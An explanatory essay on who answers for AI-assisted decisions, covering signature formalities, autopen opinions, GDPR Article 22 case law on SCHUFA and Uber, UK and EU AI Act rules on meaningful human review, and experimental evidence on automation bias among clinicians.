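# Who answers for an AI-assisted decision: human signatures and human judgment in healthcare, public administration and other high-stakes work

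## What does a signature on an AI-assisted decision do?

A person who signs an AI-assisted decision, by pen, click or cryptographic key, accepts by name that they will answer for a decision or document that an AI system largely prepared. Doctors sign clinical notes that software drafted from a recording of the visit. Benefits officials, insurers' medical reviewers, lawyers and company executives sign letters, filings and reports prepared in similar ways. The organisations they work for often point to the signature as proof that a human made the decision. Lawyers, doctors and administrators disagree about whether it proves that, and about who should explain or pay when the decision is wrong.

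Suppose a woman of 79 is in a rehabilitation clinic after breaking her hip. Her health insurer's AI system processes her records, predicts that she will be fit to go home on day 17, and drafts a letter ending her cover from that date. The draft goes into a queue, where a medical director at the insurer, a physician who has never met her, clicks "approve". The letter goes out under his name. Disputed insurance denials in the United States have followed much the same course.

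The medical director is the signer. The insurer is the institution. It chose the system, set up the queue and employs the director. The company that built or sold the system is the supplier. The patient is the person affected, and she sees only a letter and a name.

Suppose the letter was wrong. A nurse had recorded a fall on the ward, the prediction left it out, and the patient went home and broke her other hip. "Who is responsible?" can now mean several things. It can be about causal responsibility, meaning whose acts or omissions contributed to the harm. Here the supplier, the insurer and the director all contributed. It can also be about answerability, the duty to explain and justify a decision to those it affects, or liability, the legal duty to pay or be punished when a decision causes harm. These can fall on different parties. The director might owe the patient an explanation while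 the insurer owes her the money, and the supplier might have caused most of the harm and owe her neither. The director's click gives the patient somebody to ask, though it doesn't change what the software did. If he approved the letter unread, he has no reasons of his own to give her and can only repeat the draft.

### What formalities are for

Contract lawyers have long explained why a signature is worth requiring. In 1941 the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller published "Consideration and Form", an article on why courts enforce some promises only when a formality, such as a seal or a token payment, accompanies them. Kennedy (2000), in *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy*, summarizes Fuller's three reasons. A formality provides good evidence of what the parties agreed. It makes them think before they commit themselves, which Fuller called the cautionary function.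 It also clearly separates promises that courts will enforce from those they won't, so that people can plan accordingly, which Fuller called "channeling". Others have added to the list, such as Mason (2022), who includes protective and record-keeping functions in *The Signature in Law*, but Fuller's three are enough here.

Fuller was writing about promises, but the evidentiary and channelling functions of a signature carry over to refusals of cover without much trouble. The cautionary function changes, because a refusal is something one party does to another. A person about to sign a rash promise has every reason to stop and think, since the loss will be theirs, whereas a medical director's caution protects the patient.

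Fuller also asked, of each kind of promise, whether the "nature of the situation" already served the formality's purpose. He thought it did where businesses give written guarantees, so courts could enforce those guarantees without the extra formality. A formality can also survive after it stops serving its purpose, and the standard example is the wax seal. In a 1982 passage that the legal publisher CALI reprints in its casebook chapter *Bargain or Gift?*, the contracts scholar Melvin Eisenberg recalled that sealing a promise once involved a written document, hot wax and an object that stood for its owner. In most American states the seal then shrank to a printed word or the initials "L.S.", which few people signing a form notice, let alone understand. Eisenberg concluded that the old rule, under which a seal made a promise binding, had lost its justification. An "approve" button that a reviewer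 presses two hundred times a day looks much more like the printed initials than the original wax seal.

### What writing the text used to do

Fuller's account covers the act of signing. When an AI system drafts the letter, the act of writing is lost too, and it had a purpose of its own. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, call this problem decoupling, meaning that people can now produce a text without the human activity that gave it part of its value. Their opening example doesn't involve AI. In 2022, fans who had paid $599 for "hand-signed" copies of a Bob Dylan book compared photographs and found that the signatures were identical. Instead of signing the books by hand, Dylan had used an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature from a template. The publisher offered refunds and Dylan apologised.

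Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour distinguish three ways in which the process behind a text can matter. A text may be *evidence* of something hidden about its producer, such as knowledge or effort. The demand for a text may *induce* a useful process, as when a judge who has to give written reasons thinks harder about the case. Or the process may help *constitute* what the text is, so that the same words without it would be something else. For example, a document is a will only if the testator made it in the prescribed way.

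All three apply to the refusal letter. Before the software arrived, a medical director who wrote two specific paragraphs on why this patient no longer needed daily physiotherapy had almost certainly opened her file, so the paragraphs were evidence that he had. Writing them also forced him to pull scattered notes into one assessment, and he might have come across the fall while doing so. People have raised the same worry about AI scribes, which write up clinical notes, because trainees in particular do some of their reasoning about a patient while writing the note. And under a statute or the insurer's own rules, a refusal may be valid only if a physician issues it.

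When the director merely approves a letter, his click is excellent evidence that someone using his account released it at a particular minute, probably better than an ink signature. But it does little to show that he read the file. The quality of the letter no longer helps, because the system produces fluent, specific paragraphs whether or not anybody looks at them. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour point out that AI's mere availability weakens a text as evidence, so even a conscientious director who still writes his own letters gets less credit for them than he used to.

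When AI drafts a decision, the signature's role in prompting caution is weakened most. A click takes almost no effort, and any thinking that writing out the reasons used to prompt has to come from somewhere else. Reading the draft critically can supply some of it, though checking an answer differs from working one out. Experiments are needed to establish how well people check drafts and whether having to sign makes them more careful or more honest, because Fuller's argument assumes an answer.

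The click still serves the channelling function almost fully, because it marks the point where a draft becomes the insurer's decision and the patient can appeal. It may also serve the constitutive function, depending on the rule. A click is enough if the rule only requires a physician to approve the refusal, but if a physician must determine for himself that the care is unnecessary, the click doesn't show whether anyone did.

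While one person both wrote and signed the letter, nobody had to say which of these functions they cared about. The insurer got a valid decision, its auditors got a paper trail, and the patient got some assurance that a doctor had thought about her. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour call the break-up of such an arrangement second-order decoupling. They expect institutions to repair the evidence first, because the people who assess documents notice its loss at once, while the loss of deliberation is slow and spread over many people. This prediction comes from theory, and they offer no data for it. At the insurer, for example, a log showing that the director had the file open for forty seconds would satisfy an auditor who wanted evidence of review, but it would do little to make the director think.

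### The autopen and the decision behind it

Long before AI, courts and government lawyers had to distinguish signing a document from considering it. In *Goodman v Eban (J) Ltd* (1954), the English Court of Appeal considered a solicitor's bill that carried a rubber-stamp facsimile instead of a handwritten signature. The majority accepted it. According to the leading judgment, the essential requirement was that a person put their name on the document so as to authenticate it personally, and a stamp could do that. Lord Justice Denning dissented. In a passage that Landmark Chambers' *No more waiting for the ink to dry* (2019) reproduces, he objected that anyone in the office can apply a stamp, so the recipient has no guarantee that the person named gave the document any attention. He observed that people already used "rubber stamp" as a term of contempt for the opposite of "the reasoned attention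 of a sensible person". Another judge, whom the law firm Allens quotes in *Not Worth the Paper They're not Written on?*, said that even a handwritten signature indicates, but does not necessarily prove, that the signer personally considered and approved the document.

The fullest treatment is *Whether the President May Sign a Bill by Directing That His Signature Be Affixed* (2005), from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the US Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law. Under the Constitution, a President who approves a bill "shall sign it", and the office considered whether a subordinate could sign for him, for instance with an autopen.

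The Office said yes, mainly on historical grounds. When the framers wrote the word "sign", English and American courts already accepted that a person could have someone else sign for them and be bound just as firmly by the document. Attorneys General had applied the same principle to officials since 1824, when William Wirt advised that a Secretary of the Treasury too ill to write his name could use a stamp. So the President could delegate the writing of his signature, but not the decision to approve the bill. The Office quoted an 1855 opinion that approving a bill is a personal act, like a senator's vote, which nobody else can perform.

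Barack Obama relied on this advice in 2011, when he authorised an autopen to sign legislation while he was abroad. That August, the law professor Josh Blackman's post *In sum, the President's use of the auto-pen* (2011) drew attention to an article arguing that a signature made outside the President's presence, whether by machine or by another person, is unconstitutional. The two sides disagreed about whether the signature only authenticates a decision the President has already made or is itself a step in making law, which would require him to sign personally.

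The older opinions collected by the Office of Legal Counsel are more useful for the refusal letter than the President's case, because they concern routine paperwork in bulk. In 1917 the Acting Attorney General allowed the Farm Loan Commissioner's engraved signature on certificates attached to bonds, provided that the signing was the Commissioner's "own conscious and deliberate act" and that he had satisfied himself, before the bonds went out, that what he certified was true. In 1918 the head of a Navy bureau could have others affix his signature to orders and vouchers once he had "passed judgment" on them. Under a 1954 memorandum, the President could sign once for a group of US marshals' commissions, though as a precaution the paper he signed should list each appointee by name. The Office also cited the rule in contract law that the person named is bound even if someone else wrote the name,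 "because, in law, the signature is his", as a Kentucky court put it in 1830.

An autopen signs for a person who has made the decision, whereas the medical director signs a refusal letter after a machine has done much of the deciding. Nobody doubts that the click was his, but the Office thought an official could delegate the act of signing. The doubt is about whether he exercised his own judgment, which the Office thought an official had to do, and signing by hand would not resolve it. The opinion doesn't bind a private insurer or address compensation for a broken hip. It does suggest looking at whether the signer exercised judgment when somebody points to a signature as proof of a human decision.

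A fair objection is that people have always signed work that others drafted. Presidents do not write the bills they sign, and ministers, judges and hospital consultants put their names to work that assistants prepared. An AI draft need not be any worse, and it may well be more accurate than a tired assistant's. But the assistant has read the file, can explain the draft, and can get into trouble over it. When an AI system drafts a patient's letter, possibly no one has considered that patient before the letter reaches the signer, whose judgment is then the only human judgment involved.

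### "I wrote this", "I checked this", "I authorise this"

A person who signs may mean any of these, and readers often assume more than the signer intended.

"I wrote this" is a statement about the past, and in the director's case it is untrue. *ClawXiv* (Kornai, 2026), a design for an archive of research papers that people write with AI systems, argues that if an AI system produced the substance of a draft and a human made only minor corrections, a signature claiming authorship is false. The signature should instead be read as the human's approval of the text. Kornai plans to store the unaltered AI draft as a bottom layer, record each round of human edits as a separate signed layer, and have the person releasing the paper sign the whole stack as approved. (The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 contributed the paper's own section on layered signatures, which Kornai reviewed and accepted.) For refusal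 letters, such a record would show exactly what the director had changed. It would help less where he had changed nothing, because a director who spent an hour on the file and agreed would probably leave the same untouched draft as one who never opened it.

Saying "I authorise this" is an act rather than a report, like saying "I resign". If the speaker has the power to authorise something, saying the words authorises it. The director's click ends the cover whether or not he has read anything. He can authorise carelessly or without the authority to do so, but an authorisation can't be false in the way a claim of authorship can. It also has to come from somebody who will still be there to answer for it. Kornai argues that a language model has no continuous identity from one session to the next, so accountability has to attach to the person who holds the signing key.

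The remaining claim, "I checked this", is about what the signer did before signing, and it is the one the patient most needs to be true. The President has to decide whether to approve a bill because it is a command, whereas the Farm Loan Commissioner had to satisfy himself that his certificate was true because it stated facts. The refusal letter both states that the patient can manage at home and stops her payments. A director who signs it meaning only to authorise its release also puts his name to a medical finding, and the patient will reasonably suppose that a doctor looked into it.

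The check can fail through rubber-stamping, which is approving an output without judging it, or through automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. A director who clears forty letters in ten minutes is rubber-stamping, and probably knows it. A director who reads the nurse's note about the fall in the file and still accepts the prediction may be showing automation bias, and could sincerely tell the patient that he had checked.

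## When does the law accept that a human made the decision?

When a medical director signs forty letters in ten minutes, European data protection law may still treat them as decisions that a machine made alone. The central rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. If the 79-year-old patient and her insurer were in the EU, losing her cover would almost certainly count as a significant effect.

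There are three exceptions. An institution may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. An institution that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, put their case and contest the result. The exceptions are narrower for health data. An insurer that automated a decision to end cover based on medical records could not rely on the insurance contract alone, and would need the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. The EU's Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that the "right" in Article 22 is in principle a prohibition, so an institution can break it even if no one has complained.

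Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends largely on the word "solely". If any human step took a decision outside the article, one click would be enough. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an algorithm's recommendation, and notes that one could argue Article 22 does not apply to her decision.

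European data protection authorities ruled out the easiest version of that argument in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. As *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises them, a decision is solely automated unless a human was meaningfully involved. The involvement must be more than symbolic, and it must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The medical director has both, at least on paper, because he is a physician and can refuse to release a letter. It is harder to tell whether his involvement is more than symbolic, because the guidelines set no minimum time or number of pages read.

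### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses personal data to calculate how likely people are to repay a loan, and supplies the scores to lenders. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA about a woman called OQ in the court papers, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information and its business partners made the decisions.

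Suppliers of AI systems often describe their role in much the same way as SCHUFA did. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse accepted SCHUFA's position, and OQ went to court. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU said that an agency takes a decision within Article 22 when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". It split Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that software had produced the score. On the third condition, the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases".

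The court was mainly worried that OQ might not get an explanation of her score from either company. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score. The bank might have to, but it generally would not have the information.

The court looked at how regularly the refusal followed the score, not at what the bank's employee did with the application. A supplier might calculate discharge dates and send them to health insurers, whose medical directors end cover on the predicted day in almost every case. By the same reasoning, the supplier may have made the decision itself, even though a physician's name is on the letter.

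It is uncertain how far the judgment reaches. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court of Justice took its account of the banks' habits from the referring court, so other claimants will have to establish the facts about their own lenders, employers or insurers. The judgment also gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The rate of agreement alone would be a poor measure, because if a prediction is right 97 times in 100, a director who works through every file will nearly always agree with it, and so will one who opens none. The court also said that the score played "a determining role", which leaves a careful director some room to argue, if he has evidence, that the file determined his answer and the prediction merely matched it.

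### What Uber could not show

Uber has made that kind of argument in court twice in Amsterdam, with opposite results. The company had deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. Its software looked for signs of fraud, and a team of employees then dealt with the alerts. In the first ruling, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, the court accepted that deactivation needed a unanimous decision by two members of that team, and so was not automated. *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a note by the law firm De Clercq, shows that the court found "meaningful human intervention" on little more than Uber's own explanation that specialists investigated each alert using internal protocols and their experience. Drivers' groups objected that the 2021 rulings put an undue burden of proof on workers, according to Vice's *Landmark ruling forces Uber to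 share data with drivers in the Netherlands*.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view on 4 April 2023. *Uber judgment*, by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, describes the process as Uber presented it. Software called ERAF used dozens of rules to check for fraud. Two members of the operational risk team then made the final decision, under protocols that required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's output. As described, this was a better arrangement than the insurer's, because it had two reviewers and written instructions to look beyond the software's output.

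For three of the four drivers, the judges held that Uber had still decided solely by automated means. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the team worked in Kraków, and that Uber had not shown that its manual investigations were much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, before deciding. Jacob Turner, a barrister at Fountain Court who advised the drivers' lawyer, notes that the appeal judges overturned the earlier finding on human review.

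The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed the driver before the deactivation, nobody disputed this, and the judges found it plausible that a human had really intervened. The software and the team were the same for all four drivers, but Uber could point to an interview only with this one.

An interview is imperfect evidence, because a reviewer can study a file closely without calling anybody, and a company can hold a scripted call after it has made up its mind. But a conversation can at least bring up information the software did not have, as a call to the rehabilitation ward might have brought up the patient's fall. The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the Kraków employees had done enough, though it did not find that they had done nothing. Both courts heard broadly the same description of the process, but the appeal judges wanted more than a description.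 This fits the GDPR's accountability principle, which the CJEU restated in the SCHUFA case. Under that principle, the organisation responsible for processing personal data must be able to demonstrate that it complies.

The finding also determined who got an explanation. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Metikoš reports that the Court of Appeal limited this right to solely automated decisions. Uber and Ola, a rival ride company in a linked case, had to disclose which factors their systems considered and how much weight each carried in aggregate, despite claiming trade secrecy. The driver who had been to an interview could not use this right. Under the Dutch reading, a person can therefore lose the right to an explanation of the software if a court accepts the human signature on the decision as meaningful.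 Metikoš prefers the view of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted such a request even though the decision was not fully automated. He was writing before the EU finished its AI Act. Article 86 of that Act now provides a right to an explanation of some decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output.

Uber did not comply promptly. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

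### A fine for having no review at all

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The fine, the second largest yet under the GDPR, concerns different conduct from the 2023 judgment. The case began with complaints by 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

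The Dutch authority found that Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, explains that these decisions were automated because of "the complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

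Uber disputes part of this. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, published by Reuters, reported that the software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to inflate fares. Uber replied that such suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions, for which the authority has published no total, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber also told reporters that it ended the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations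 in 2022. By October 2026 Uber had appealed, and the courts had not given a final decision.

In the 2023 case there were reviewers, and the judges had to decide whether their review was meaningful. The 2026 fine rests on a finding that there was no reviewer. A court could therefore uphold the whole fine without deciding how much review is enough. The 2023 case, though smaller, is the more useful guide for an insurer whose director clicks through a queue of decisions.

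The fine does bear on the timing of human review. The authority treated each suspension as a separate decision, so Uber's point that people reviewed permanent deactivations does not answer the complaint about suspensions. A driver who cannot work this week loses this week's income even if someone restores the account next week. By the same logic, an insurer that stopped paying on day 17 and had a physician look at the file on day 20 would have made an automated decision on day 17.

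### The British version

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This puts into statute roughly how the European guidelines had interpreted "solely".

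The consequences of failing the test have changed more. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by the law firm blog Inside Privacy. A British employer may now let software reject job applicants by itself if the employer has an ordinary legal basis for using their data, tells them about the decision, and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A general ban remains for automated decisions that use health data or other sensitive categories, unless the person explicitly consents, or the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Automating the patient's refusal letter would therefore still be hard to justify in Britain.

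The *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) now contains counterpart sections for law enforcement, which came fully into force on the same day. Anyone applying them has to consider how far the decision rested on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. The sections also let a minister, with Parliament's approval, declare that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Such a declaration could one day lead to a different result from the one a court would have reached, for example by accepting a review process that the court would have called symbolic.

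For now, the fullest British account of the test is the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which was open for comment from 31 March to 29 May and was still a draft in June. As Inside Privacy describes it, the person overseeing the system should have the training and qualifications to understand its logic, outputs, limitations and risks. People who design a system do not count as its reviewers, because they finish their work long before it processes any individual's case.

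The recruitment study that the ICO published alongside the draft compares what employers believed about their human review with what their managers did. The ICO worked with more than 30 employers, all volunteers, between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers' tools typically scored each applicant for "fit" from written answers and skills tests. Hiring managers saw the scores on a dashboard and chose who went through to the next stage. Most of the employers called this decision support, with a human in charge.

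The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the study, disagrees. Its test is whether a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it is applied, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone and can see every applicant's answers, but she looks first at the greens, reads some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has rubber-stamped the red rejections, which are therefore solely automated.

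So a single process can produce human decisions for some applicants and automated ones for others. The manager weighs up the scores and answers of successful candidates but rejects the rest with a click. She has the same powers over both groups but no reason to use them for the candidates marked red. The ICO says meaningful involvement has to cover every candidate. In its example of an acceptable process, a recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and responses, has other material such as CVs to hand, and then decides on each person.

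An insurer's refusals are the equivalent of the red pile, and a director who studied only the doubtful approvals would fail the patients with most to lose. The study does not give the share of employers or applicants affected, and the firms that volunteered may well be more careful than others. It is still good evidence that an employer can sincerely believe a human reviews every application when, for many applicants, no one does.

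The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government figures in which only 1% of British businesses handling digitised personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024, rising to 10% among the largest. The assessment notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support", and infers that the true figure is low because these systems keep some human involvement. The recruitment study gives reason to doubt that inference, since most employers in it used the same label, often wrongly. The assessment also reports that 84% of organisations using AI say they check its outputs, but this figure too relies on organisations' own descriptions of human involvement.

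### What the AI Act adds

Data protection law applies to a decision about one person, while the EU's AI Act regulates the system and its use. The Act divides the work of human oversight between the supplier and the institution, and its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many that manage workers. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) examines the facial recognition check Uber used to confirm that the registered driver was using an account. Two failed checks in a row ended the driver's contract, and the failures reportedly affected drivers from ethnic minorities especially. The paper concludes that such a system can count as high-risk because it makes decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship.

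Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the institution must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

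These duties do not yet apply, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Meeting these duties would not settle whether a human made a given decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues from the SCHUFA ruling that a decision can still be solely automated under Article 22 even when supplier and institution have both complied with the AI Act. The Act governs how they set the system up. An insurer could appoint a qualified physician, warn him about automation bias and give him a working "reject" button, and he could still approve every draft without reading it.

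The same paper observes that Article 22 has so far not addressed automation bias. The guidelines and the Uber judgment are aimed at people who don't really review cases. A physician who opens the file, reads the nurse's note about the fall and sincerely prefers the prediction has reviewed the case, and would probably satisfy both. Only the SCHUFA reasoning might apply to him, based on the pattern of his decisions, but no court has yet applied it to such a reviewer. The paper also suggests that the supplier and the institution may be jointly responsible under data protection law, which is separate from liability for a defective product.

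The table compares the tests. Public bodies also have to satisfy rules of administrative law on which official must decide.

| Test | Who must review | With what power | When | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the European guidelines | A person with authority and competence | To change the decision | Before the decision affects the person, on the Dutch authority's approach | The institution, under its general duty to demonstrate compliance |
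| SCHUFA ruling (CJEU) | The court named no reviewer; it looked at how strongly the lender relied on the score | Not examined | The decision can already exist when the agency produces the score | The national court established the reliance; the agency must be able to show that it processed the data lawfully |
| Uber appeal, Amsterdam (2023) | Employees who demonstrably influence the result | To confirm or rule out fraud | Before permanent deactivation | Uber, which failed for three drivers out of four |
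| UK Articles 22A to 22D, as the ICO reads them | A trained person, for every individual affected | Authority and discretion to alter the decision | Before the decision is applied | The institution; the regulator faulted employers who could not demonstrate how they limited over-reliance on scores |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | People whom the institution assigns, with competence, training and authority | To disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system | While the system is in use, with no general duty to review each decision | The supplier for the design, the institution for staffing and support |

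## Do people catch the AI's errors before they sign?

A medical director can satisfy most of these tests and still miss the nurse's note about the fall, ending cover for a patient who needs it. He may also reject a correct draft and extend the clinic stay of a patient who was ready to go home. His review makes the insurer's decisions more accurate only if he corrects more errors than he introduces.

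### The arithmetic of review

Let *e* be the AI system's error rate. Let *d* be the detection rate, here the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches and puts right. Let *f* be the wrongful override rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Review lowers the number of errors only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The left side counts the errors the reviewer corrects, as a share of all cases, and the right side counts the ones he introduces.

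Suppose the insurer's system drafts 10,000 letters and gets 3% of them wrong. The director catches 40% of the wrong drafts and overturns 1% of the right ones. He corrects 120 of the 300 errors but spoils 97 of the 9,700 correct drafts, so the number of wrong letters falls only from 300 to 277. Now suppose the supplier improves the system until only 1% of drafts are wrong, while the director's rates stay the same. He corrects 40 errors and adds 99, so the number of wrong letters rises from 100 to 159. At these rates, he adds more errors than he corrects once the system's error rate drops below about 2.4%.

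In other words, review helps if more than half of the overrides are right. In the first case the director overrides 217 drafts and is right about 120 of them. In the second he overrides 139 and is right about 40. An auditor who knew only the override rates, 2.17% and 1.39%, could not tell that review helped in the first case and did harm in the second.

The test so far treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. If a missed error does harm *M* and a wrongful override does harm *W*, the test becomes *e* × *d* × *M* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *W*. In the second case, the director's review is worth having if a missed error does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a wrongful override (99 ÷ 40 ≈ 2.5). A wrongful refusal that ends in a second broken hip is easily that much worse than a few unneeded nights in a clinic. But the override can be the more harmful mistake,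 as when a radiologist dismisses a correct warning of cancer.

The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time and cases where the reviewer replaces one wrong answer with another. Still, it shows which numbers an institution would need before it could say that its signers make decisions safer. Few institutions have those numbers, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

### Wrong suggestions in the reading room

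Radiology has supplied much of that evidence, because researchers can attach a false suggestion to a scan whose correct reading they know. The best-known experiment predates today's AI systems and only simulated AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

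The least experienced radiologists gave the right category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. The 40% detection rate in the insurer example is close to that 45.5%.

Every mammogram in the experiment came with a suggestion, so the gap reflects both the harm from wrong advice and the help from right advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions that the study measured how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than testing a tool in use. A clinic would presumably stop using a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

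Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested clinicians on a simpler question, whether a knee scan showed a torn ligament. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, 40 clinicians judged 200 ligaments with and without AI help. The AI improved their performance overall, but automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes they made while using it, and it affected clinicians at every level of expertise. Using a statistical model, Wang and colleagues estimated that hiding the AI's answer in the cases where it was most likely to mislead would cut the bias by 41.7%. They did not test this method on clinicians.

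Experience protected people more in a small 2025 study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans, and the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery, in half of them. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with false findings as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each group had only three readers, so one confident radiologist could shift the result considerably, but the study suggests that readers don't inevitably fall for false alarms.

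Missing something because the AI missed it may be a different problem from accepting a false alarm. A false alarm directs the reader to a particular spot, where an expert can look and disagree. When the AI marks nothing, the reader has to search the whole image unprompted. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, dropped from 71% to 39% when the AI overlooked the cancer. The researchers also recorded where readers looked, and found that they fixed on fewer points and looked for less time in the cases the AI had wrongly cleared. The medical director's position is closer to this one, because a draft that leaves out the fall contains no statement about it for him to dispute.

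### Doctors with language models

Radiologists have the scan in front of them, whereas doctors who consult a large language model get an argument in fluent prose, often with references. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials of doctors using these models. In an early one, Goh and colleagues gave doctors GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and found no statistically significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning over doctors with ordinary reference tools, though GPT-4 did very well by itself. In a later trial on managing patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without but took longer, and they did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone. In 2026 Everett and colleagues tested having the AI give its opinion before or after the doctor. Doctors did better with either order than with conventional resources, but working with the AI again gave them no automatic advantage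 over the AI alone.

A dermatology study shows where a physician working with an AI can lose accuracy. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. It ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model from 2025 that newer systems have overtaken. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions unaided. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and gave a final answer.

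The physicians' accuracy, the usual measure of the assistant's success, rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

That compares doctors who have CORA with doctors who don't. The published counts also let us compare the doctors' final answers with CORA's, which shows what the doctors contributed as reviewers. CORA was right on 644 of the 736 occasions (87.5%), and the physicians' final answers were right on 608. Accepting every CORA answer would therefore have produced 92 errors, compared with 128 when physicians decided. The physicians' final answers were right on 31 of the 92 occasions when CORA was wrong, a detection rate of 34%. But they were wrong on 67 of the 644 occasions when CORA was right, usually because the physicians stuck to a mistaken answer of their own.

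| Case | AI's errors | Reviewer corrects | Reviewer adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 letters, AI wrong in 3% (hypothetical) | 300 | 120 | 97 | 277 |
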